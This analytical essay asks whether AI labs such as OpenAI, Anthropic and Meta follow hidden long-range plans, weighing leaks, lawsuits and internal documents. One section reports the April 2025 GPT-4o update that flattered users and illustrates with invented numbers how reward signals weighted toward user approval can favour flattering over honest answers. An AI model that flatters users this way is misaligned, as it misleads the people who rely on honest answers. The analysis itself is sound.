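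The same employee estimated that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, and said that growth this fast inevitably splinters a company's culture. People who arrive from Google or Amazon bring their old habits and group with others from the same company, forming "googletowns and amazontowns". A plan that needed hundreds of willing participants would be very hard to carry out in such a company. The splintering also limits what outsiders can learn from any single employee, who may describe the company's aims honestly but be right about only one part of it.

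## Which moves by AI labs looked planned but were not?

Some OpenAI staff also say that the company improvises a great deal. In Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution*, a former engineer recalls that it had no roadmap when he joined, and that progress came step by step rather than from a "master plan". But he was talking about research, and executives can have a commercial strategy that engineers never see. A better test is to compare moves that outsiders saw as strategic with what insiders and documents later revealed about them. Four of the five episodes below involve OpenAI, because leaks and lawsuits have exposed a good deal about it. The five episodes can't show how often labs in general act on a plan.

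### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and less than two months later Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more in the company. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, wrote that a cynic might connect the timing of the release with OpenAI's fundraising. OpenAI said it was a coincidence. The company did need money, since documents Kahn saw projected a loss of $544.5 million for 2022 on revenue of just under $30 million.

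Four of the people who built ChatGPT told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that its success had surprised them. OpenAI saw it as a "research preview", meant partly to collect feedback from the public. Software developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year, so the team didn't think it was releasing a major advance.

Before the launch, some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an article in *The Atlantic* quoted by the programmer Willison (2023), but the real figure passed a million within five days. These bets are better evidence than the interviews because employees made them before anyone knew the result. The launch was so quiet that many staff, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice it.

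OpenAI had also nearly abandoned the project. Greg Brockman, its president, told Kahn that early testers weren't sure what to talk to the chatbot about. The company tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions instead, but it lacked the right data and went back to the general one almost as a last resort. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told *Forbes*, as quoted by Willison (2025). This is close to the garbage can model, since the chatbot was a solution OpenAI already had before there was an occasion to use it.

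A rumour may have prompted the release of ChatGPT. In June 2026 Reuters reported, in an article republished by Inside Retail, that Altman heard in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and told staff to release a competing product as quickly as possible. Four people familiar with the matter described the order, and ChatGPT appeared two weeks later. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 but held it back for safety research, and did not release Claude until a few months after ChatGPT. OpenAI was therefore racing against a launch it expected, much like a lab in the two-lab game that cuts its testing because it thinks its rival will do the same.

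The team was following a routine, which helps explain why the hurry met so little resistance over safety. Heaven reports that the team had used the same methods as for earlier models and thought the safety standard it had set for those was high enough. Staff and outside groups tried to make the chatbot misbehave, and limited tests suggested it was slightly safer and more factual than other models.

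OpenAI had reasons to play down its planning. Critics were already calling the release dangerous and a sign that the company had become too commercial, and "research preview" sounds harmless. Reuters' sources were anonymous, and the article appeared while OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to sell shares to the public. Still, the accounts are fairly consistent. Some OpenAI staff were already working on a "super-assistant", and officials had considered launching it with GPT-4 in March 2023, so the company did intend to offer a product of this kind. Altman brought the launch forward to beat a rival. There is little sign that anyone foresaw a mass-market hit or chose the date to impress investors.

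### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost everything they said, including bad ideas. Some suspected that OpenAI had made it flattering on purpose to get them to spend more time with it. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In its own account, published on 2 May, OpenAI blamed a combination of training changes. Developers train a model partly with reward signals, which are scores that make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

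An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen without anyone asking for a flatterer. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If user feedback has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the two answers score:

- honest: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w
- flattering: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once the weight w is more than a third. At 0.3 the honest answer is ahead by 7.1 to 6.9, but at 0.4 it is behind by 6.8 to 7.2. An engineer who raised w from 0.3 to 0.4 might think of it as listening to users a little more.

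OpenAI then had a chance to catch the problem. Its standard tests looked good, and so did A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have blocked the release. It launched the update because users seemed to like it, and later admitted this was the wrong decision.

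This account comes from a company with an obvious interest in calling the episode a mistake. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that users who tried the new version had also been more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily, and that OpenAI's leaders had given such results more weight than their own specialists' doubts. That autumn, the head of ChatGPT set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The target came months after the update and can't have caused it, but it shows that returning users mattered to the company.

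The forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* is harshly critical of the company, but it blames shortsightedness rather than planning. It argues that OpenAI optimises how its models behave on the surface and pays too little attention to what they learn underneath. Its author had no inside information and later added a note telling readers to discount much of the argument. But the basic explanation, though unflattering to OpenAI, fits the company's own account.

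OpenAI wanted people to keep using ChatGPT, and it released the update despite warnings from people whose job was to judge the model's behaviour. But nobody has produced evidence that its leaders set out to make the model flatter people. The quick withdrawal of the update also suggests that they didn't, although public ridicule gave them a good reason to withdraw it either way.

### The firing of Sam Altman

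On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days. The board gave no further explanation, and people speculated about its reasons. The most dramatic theory was that the directors had seen a dangerous breakthrough and acted to stop it. This theory came from a Reuters report that researchers had warned the directors about a powerful discovery. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who keeps large bibliographies on AI, lists one article from the period that was presented as offering clues to "OpenAI's Shadowy Q✱ Project".

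Other observers suspected a dispute over commercialisation. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in *The Atlantic* that weekend about conflicts inside the company, and Willison (2023) thought their article strongly supported the view that disagreements about speed to market and safety led to the firing. In Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*, Hao traces the crisis to the launch of ChatGPT, which raised the stakes of arguments the company had always had.

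The directors who voted to remove Altman have mostly cited a lack of trust in him. Helen Toner, one of them, said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a fellow director, had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached trial in 2026, Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, were among several witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict doesn't settle whether those concerns were justified.

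All these people have a stake in the dispute. The former directors dismissed a popular chief executive and lost the fight that followed, so they have reason to stress his dishonesty. Musk, whose lawyers were trying to discredit Altman, owned a rival lab. In March 2024, a law firm hired by OpenAI also concluded that the board had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in ruling out those concerns. But people on opposite sides agree that the problem was trust, and their accounts explain the firing without a secret breakthrough.

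Trust and safety are also hard to separate here. If the board did learn about ChatGPT from Twitter, a director could reasonably see this as concealment, even though staff who thought they were releasing a minor research preview could reasonably have thought it wasn't worth a board meeting.

OpenAI's board seems to have planned Altman's dismissal but not what came next. While he was out, directors spoke to Amodei about combining OpenAI with Anthropic under Amodei's leadership, which can make the firing look like a plot to hand the company to a rival. But Inside Retail's article places the conversation after the firing, when the board was looking for options, and cites a former OpenAI executive who said under oath that the directors had considered the idea "extremely briefly". The board also went through two interim chief executives in three days.

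The directors had planned the dismissal, though. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had been thinking for at least a year about removing Altman, and the directors kept their discussions secret from Altman. The theorists were right that a few people had a hidden plan, but they mistook its purpose and reach.

Altman's return did not require a master plan on his part either. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought him back. Many no doubt supported him, but they also had money at stake in a planned share sale, which could have collapsed if the company had fallen apart. Gwern's list includes a report that OpenAI gave employees an extra month to join the sale.

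### Meta's open models

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run a model) to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use the models commercially. About a week later somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. Programmers all over the world began to adapt them, and a Google engineer wrote in a leaked memo that Meta was the clear winner because it was getting so much free labour.

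Meta does not appear to have wanted the leak, though it could look deliberate because Meta stood to benefit. If good models became free, rivals that sold access to theirs would suffer, while Meta would still earn its money from advertising. But Meta used copyright notices to try to stop the copies from spreading, and two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg demanding an explanation. The limited release was also not new for Meta, whose researchers had shared an earlier language model in much the same way in 2022. Hundreds of people outside the company could get the weights, and any one of them could have leaked the files.

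Meta's openness became deliberate soon afterwards. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 free for most commercial uses, and a year later Zuckerberg published a letter explaining why. He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, and that he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed technology as it had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps. He also expected outside developers to improve the models, and pointed out that Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its data centre designs.

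Zuckerberg's letter is good evidence of Meta's strategy in 2024 and weaker evidence of his intentions in February 2023. Executives sometimes have reason to exaggerate their foresight, because investors like to hear that a success was planned. The record fits a strategy that emerged from events and that Meta's leaders later adopted. Meta's habit of sharing research led to a limited release, someone leaked the model, and Meta then saw how much it could gain from wider distribution.

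The policy was also less firm than the letter made it sound. By July 2025 Zuckerberg was writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, without releasing the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions. The change is easier to explain if openness was a policy that Meta kept for as long as it was useful, though it could also fit a long-term plan to undermine rivals if Meta had only changed its means.

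### OpenAI's president and the super PAC

Unlike the other episodes, the fifth certainly involved a plan, which its organizers announced. Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a network of super PACs, American political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) describes it as a $100 million push against tougher AI laws, modeled on Fairshake, a group that had used the cryptocurrency industry's money to help unseat a US senator. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Given Brockman's position, it was easy to conclude that OpenAI was using his money to fight regulation.

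The network soon spent about $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI safety law, in a congressional primary that he narrowly lost, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Groups that favoured safeguards spent more than twice as much supporting him.

OpenAI's staff were deeply divided over this. At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain the company's relationship with the network. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports from internal messages that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff a statement on 1 June before OpenAI published it. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that the company had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans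 had acted in a personal capacity, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He and his wife had given $25 million of a promised $50 million. The public learned of his decision only at the end of September, when *The New York Times* reported it (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

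Seven employees had gone further and given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up partly to counter Leading the Future. Most of it came from one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. Mission Local found that none of Brockman's employees had matched Brockman's giving and that they had instead supported groups in favour of regulation. Their donations were tiny compared with the $75.8 million that Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised by the end of June, but they made the disagreement public.

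Staff pressure may have forced Brockman to retreat. Lovely's headline says it did, and Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company, though it has an interest in appearing effective. The dates leave some doubt. Leading the Future had said that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, so the payment was already late when staff confronted Lehane in May. Brockman may have been hesitating for his own reasons, or because of earlier complaints. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) emphasises public hostility to the network, but one of its examples, an open letter from more than 100 Democratic campaign workers, dates from September, too late to explain a message Brockman sent in June. The message does point to the staff, although an executive writing to unhappy employees would probably say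 that anyway.

The researchers did have unusual power. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, explains that people who can improve the most advanced models are extremely scarce, and that competition for them has driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation if they want to keep these researchers. Staff say they helped move OpenAI from resisting state AI laws towards supporting some. A company spokesperson instead attributed the change to the rapid advance of OpenAI's own technology. Executives had also noticed the political backlash against AI.

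Anthropic's leaders face similar pressure. Curi reports that researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Curi also reports that when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly attacked Anthropic's safety practices, several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. But researchers' power has limits. Shortly after Brockman's retreat became public, OpenAI dismissed three employees, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. The three, all safety researchers, dispute the company's account, according to the Associated Press.

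It is easier to believe that OpenAI's staff opposed Leading the Future than that the company had nothing to do with it. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Lehane gave advice while the network was being created, which OpenAI confirms. People in AI policy circles also think he chose one of its two leaders, and neither organisation denied this when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's advocacy arm, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, and later that the "corporate funders all have a say".

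Leamer's messages are some evidence of a link to OpenAI, because he had no obvious reason to invent one that would embarrass the company. But he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. The network says it has never received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI says that neither it nor the Brockmans ever funded Leamer's group. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, calls OpenAI's statements lies and thinks the company is trying to distance itself from the network. The evidence supports the narrower charge that at least two senior people at OpenAI helped a political campaign that suited the company's interests at the time, and that OpenAI's June statement left out Lehane's part in it.

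In this case, some executives had a plan that much of their own research staff rejected. The result looked erratic to officials in Washington, who complained to Curi's sources that AI companies opposed regulation at some points and supported it at others. One person close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. An observer who thought of OpenAI as a single player might have suspected it of deliberately backing both sides.

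The campaigning continued after Brockman's retreat. Leading the Future still had Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million, and OpenAI itself is now one of several backers of a new group, the American Infrastructure Alliance. Yildirim says the group will work with local politicians from 2027 to prevent bans on data centres.

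## Where do the labs' own words and documents show intent?

Leading the Future had an announced purpose, but the best evidence of long-range aims that a lab keeps private is what its leaders wrote to each other. The largest collection of such messages comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of turning a charity he had helped fund into a business. Both sides published private messages from the company's early years.

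### From nonprofit to company

OpenAI (2024) released emails to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company too. In November 2015, before the launch, he told Altman that the planned structure didn't "seem optimal" and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. By 2017 OpenAI's pressing problem was money. That July, Sutskever estimated that it could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, with less than $10 billion of hardware, which was still far more than it was raising from donors.

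Nine days later Brockman sent Musk a three-step path. OpenAI would be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company making AI and hardware from 2018, and a government project at a date he marked with question marks. OpenAI took the second step late, creating its for-profit arm in March 2019.

OpenAI's founders couldn't agree on who would control the company. Musk wanted more than half of the shares and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew. On 20 September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told him that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email they asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, whether AGI was really his main motivation, and how it fitted his political goals. They also admitted that hopes of a financial return in two or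 three years had been driving their decisions. Musk answered nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

These emails are strong evidence that OpenAI's leaders intended to change its structure well before they did, but much weaker evidence of a single plan behind the change. Two founders who had worked with Altman for almost two years couldn't tell what he wanted, so outsiders have reason to doubt their own guesses.

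### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawyers also obtained Brockman's private journal. On 6 November 2017, after breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He added that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him. He thought converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

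Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the journal on 15 January 2026, when she sent the case to trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), she compared it with a September 2017 email in which Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, told Musk that Brockman would like to keep the nonprofit structure. Because of the contrast, she let Musk's fraud claim go to a jury, without ruling on whether it was true.

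OpenAI published longer extracts the next day. *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says that Musk had demanded a commitment to the nonprofit, two more board seats, and a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not quit for some time. They thought it would be deceptive to accept and then convert, so they never accepted. On this reading, the man who wrote the line about a lie was deciding against deceiving Musk.

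The longer text partly supports this. Brockman immediately drafted a more honest statement, that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. His list of options put a well-funded nonprofit second, behind a benefit corporation and ahead of quitting. He also wrote that it was "not super clear how we get there", which suggests he had no finished scheme. But OpenAI's explanation accounts less well for his remark that Musk's complaint would be correct. That remark was about what they were leaving unsaid, and people can mislead by omission without agreeing to a false promise.

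The concealment was also limited, because Musk had spent the summer negotiating a for-profit with these same people and knew they had wanted one. They may have hidden from him that they still wanted one and would rather create it without him.

Brockman also understood what the nonprofit was worth to OpenAI's reputation. In January 2018 he told Musk that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that keeping it meant trying their best to remain a nonprofit. He gave a duty to humanity as the reason, but in the same email he reported a "very large appetite" among investors. Musk had similarly said the previous September that they must change the structure without losing the moral high ground. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that Brockman's journal included notes on the best way to get a billion dollars for himself. He testified that the mission was his first priority,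 and he may well have wanted both the mission and the money.

### What the jury decided

The trial opened on 27 April 2026 and covered only three of Musk's dozens of claims: that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust, that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them break the trust. It did not cover the fraud claim that the journal had helped keep alive.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, 2026, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). So neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether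 OpenAI's leaders had made a charitable promise or broken it.

Both sides have claimed more than this. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" and said it meant that Musk had saved up his claims as a weapon against a competitor. The jurors found that Musk sued too late, but they did not decide why. Musk, who said he would appeal, wrote that the only question was "WHEN they did it", according to The Decoder (2026). His wording assumes that they did it, but nobody answered that question.

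After two weeks of testimony in Musk v. Altman, a Bloomberg Law reporter had not seen a "smoking-gun document" and thought the case had come down to whom to believe (*Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026).

### When OpenAI meant to stop sharing

OpenAI's move away from openness is the clearest case of a reversal that its leaders expected from the start. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to their goal. He wrote that the company's name referred to sharing the benefits of AI with everyone once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives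 (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

OpenAI did become less open. In 2019 it at first held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, and in 2023 it published very little about how it built GPT-4. Sutskever then told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its work so freely. His email shows that he already expected OpenAI to stop sharing seven years before that interview, although his statement sounds like a change of mind.

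Of the evidence from the labs, this comes closest to the theory about Anthropic's pause commitment, that a company attracted recruits with a principle its leaders expected to drop. But Sutskever also argued on safety grounds that an unscrupulous group with enough hardware could misuse published work. And although OpenAI's founders kept the part about recruitment to themselves, they didn't hide the possibility of a change. When a fact-checker from WIRED asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted a reply that this "might not be the best approach" in the longer term, and Musk approved it.

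### The exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees would lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, unless they agreed never to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed, according to a passage from Piper's first report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. For many, the equity was most of their pay, and it could be worth millions of dollars.

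OpenAI pressed people to sign quickly. In two cases Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative answered that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Another former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then changed the threat, telling him he could not take part in future share sales. Because the company's shares didn't trade publicly, he might never have been able to sell his stake.

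Altman apologised the day after the first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Piper then obtained papers that made these statements harder to believe. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the holding company for employees' equity. Those papers gave the company several ways to cancel equity or stop people from selling it. OpenAI did not answer when Piper asked whether the papers contradicted Altman's statement.

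At least some people at OpenAI were deliberately using employees' own equity to keep them quiet. Altman may have been telling the truth, since a chief executive can sign a long legal document without reading every clause. It is harder to believe that Kwon didn't know, because he is a lawyer and his letter stated the threat in one plain sentence. Someone also chose to make the second threat after the first had failed, though Piper couldn't find out who. The terms may have stayed in the paperwork for five years out of routine, but OpenAI probably hadn't just copied them from a standard form, because an employment lawyer told Piper that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

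OpenAI backed down within a week. In a memo described in CNBC's report for NBC Los Angeles, it promised former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity or enforce the non-disparagement terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered a majority of former staff, but not those whose agreements bound both sides.

The agreements also weaken the argument that someone would have revealed a hidden plan if there were one. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose a lot of money by talking, so their silence is even weaker evidence against such a plan than insiders' silence usually is.

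### A strategy for ChatGPT

Another OpenAI document became public through *US v. Google*, the antitrust case over Google's search engine. OpenAI staff wrote it in late 2024 as a strategy for ChatGPT for the first half of 2025, and the court released a partly redacted copy. The staff wanted to turn the chatbot into a super-assistant that would know its users well and become their interface to the internet. The table compares some of the strategy's points with what followed.

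| Strategy paper | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT should know and understand its user | From April 2025, let it draw on a user's past conversations |
| It should carry out tasks, not just answer questions | Released Operator, which uses websites for people, in January 2025, and a broader agent in July |
| It should be the user's interface to the internet | Released a web browser, Atlas, in October 2025 |
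| Not relying on advertising gives OpenAI more freedom | Began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 |

Anyone who had read the paper in January 2025 could have predicted the first three moves fairly well, though not their dates. Some OpenAI staff had been using the term "super-assistant" since 2022, so the aim had lasted for years, and separate products served it, which makes it strategic intent of the kind Canon had. The paper also linked product plans to policy by calling for people to be able to choose ChatGPT as the default assistant on other companies' devices. In April 2025, the head of ChatGPT testified in the same case that OpenAI would be interested in buying Google's browser, Chrome.

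The paper would have misled its reader about advertising. It did not rule out advertisements, but it described doing without them as a strength, and little more than a year later OpenAI was testing them. Competition also disrupted the company's schedule. In December 2025, after Google released a strong new model, Altman declared a "code red" and postponed several projects, including advertising, so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI's leaders kept their goal, but rivals and the need for money strongly influenced what the company did next.

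### The dismissed safety researchers

OpenAI's firing of three researchers is much harder to interpret, because neither side has released the main evidence. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

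The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

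The exit agreements are a reason to take the researchers' complaint seriously, since OpenAI had already used its power over departing staff to prevent criticism, but they don't show that it did so again. The researchers may have broken a real rule, and managers may have enforced it more strictly because they disliked what the researchers were saying. Outsiders would need to see the messages to METR, and know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people who were not critics, to judge whether that happened.

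### Documents from other labs

OpenAI may look more calculating than its rivals partly because more of its founders' private correspondence has been published than that of any other lab's founders. But some comparable documents from other labs exist.

Anthropic's most revealing document is a fundraising document from 2023. In April of that year, TechCrunch reported that the company was telling investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Anthropic published its pause commitment five months later. If its leaders believed what they told investors, they had reason to expect that a long pause could leave the company permanently behind. This supports the claim that they had the foresight required by the hidden-plan account of the commitment. But companies often exaggerate the stakes when raising money, and knowing that keeping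 a promise could hurt the company is different from planning to drop it.

Anthropic has also run at least one project that it meant to keep secret. It bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them to train its models. Staff wrote in a planning document, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." The Washington Post reported on the document in January 2026, after a court unsealed it. A judge had already ruled that scanning the purchased books was lawful. The project fits the definition of a hidden plan, but its aim was to get training data, which is much narrower than a secret strategy for the whole company.

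Amodei's messages to staff are franker than his essays, but they show little sign of a scheme. The Information (2026) describes a 1,600-word message in which he called OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon "safety theater". Another, which WIRED obtained in 2025, shows him openly adjusting his principles to an incentive. He explained why Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states despite his misgivings, and wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from the company's success was a "pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

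Authors who sued Meta over copyright obtained an internal memo about LibGen, an online library of pirated books. According to the memo, staff had permission to train on LibGen after taking the question to "MZ", evidently Zuckerberg, and Meta would not disclose this. In a 2025 message reported by *The New York Times*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told AI staff that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and recommended a 60-hour week. CNBC found from Nevada records that xAI had given up its benefit corporation status by May 2024 without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. The records show that someone made this decision but don't give the reason.

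### Believing in the mission

The labs have stated many of their aims publicly. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said that it would try to build it. The charter is enough to show that the company hopes to automate most jobs. So another possible explanation for the labs' behaviour is that their leaders have a long-term plan, announce it and believe in it.

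The founders' private words give this some support. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In its public announcement that December, OpenAI used loftier language, promising to work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Anthropic's founders reasoned much as Altman had. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company compares the likely effects of AI to those of the industrial and scientific revolutions and says it isn't confident AI's effects will be good. Its leaders have argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among those in front.

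Someone who holds this belief has a reason to do most of the things that make critics suspicious. The leading lab needs billions of dollars, so it has to attract investors, and it stops publishing so that careless rivals can't copy its work. The belief can also explain why people who feared a race founded new companies and joined it, which competition can't explain. Altman's email is better evidence of sincerity than a press release, but he was trying to recruit Musk, who already feared Google's AI, so he had a reason to put it that way.

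Some critics accept that the belief is sincere and think that makes it worse. In a 2024 *First Monday* article, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the pursuit of AGI grew out of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, the promise of a utopia in the distant future lets the labs' leaders excuse harm to people alive now. Karen Hao, in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), compares the companies to colonial empires, which used talk of a civilising mission to justify taking other people's resources.

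Gebru and Torres's account groups together people who want opposite things. Some effective altruists work at Anthropic, while others campaign to stop the labs from building such systems, so shared ideas can't by themselves explain why some joined the race. The account also fits Meta and Google less well, since both had large businesses to protect from rivals whatever their leaders thought about the distant future.

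Sincere belief doesn't exclude self-interest, either. It is very convenient for people who own part of a company to conclude that the world will be safer if that company leads. People who are sincere at the start also may not stay sincere. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation based partly on Sutskever's memos about Altman and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei had made while working at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew's summary, the magazine argued that OpenAI systematically abandoned its founding commitment to safety as it grew. Both men had fallen out with Altman, and Amodei now runs a rival, so their accounts are not neutral. But even if those accounts are entirely accurate, leaders who meant what they said in 2015 and gradually gave it up could have left the same record.

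## Do AI labs warn of danger as a sales or lobbying strategy?

The most public belief of the labs' leaders is that AI could cause a catastrophe. Companies rarely tell customers that a product like theirs might kill everyone, so many critics suspect that the warnings have another purpose. Some think the warnings are advertising, because they make the technology sound very powerful. Others think the labs are lobbying for rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In either case, the labs would have a strategic intent that they don't admit to.

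### The case for each claim

Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, made the claim that these warnings are advertising in 2023, when OpenAI was starting to sell its models to businesses. He argued that talk of an AI apocalypse doesn't scare business customers away, because they are paying for fearsome power. The claim also explains why the labs emphasise the risk of extinction, which makes a chatbot sound impressive, over its tendency to invent facts.

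Warnings and sales talk do appear side by side. In a post that calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, OpenAI cites the capabilities of its own model Astra as a reason to act. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in April 2026 that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and rule by a small elite. But she predicted that OpenAI's positive message would win, so she evidently didn't think fear was the better sales pitch.

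The claim that AI labs warn of danger to win favourable rules is popular with investors and some officials. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm later backed Leading the Future, compared AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because it made them rich. He thought chief executives who ask for regulation were the bootleggers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks has also argued that safeguards for advanced systems could weigh more heavily on smaller companies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

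Suppose a licence to train advanced models costs $30 million a year in tests, staff and lawyers. That is 0.1% of the $30 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in April 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $60 million. The large company might gladly pay if the licence requirement kept the start-up out of the market.

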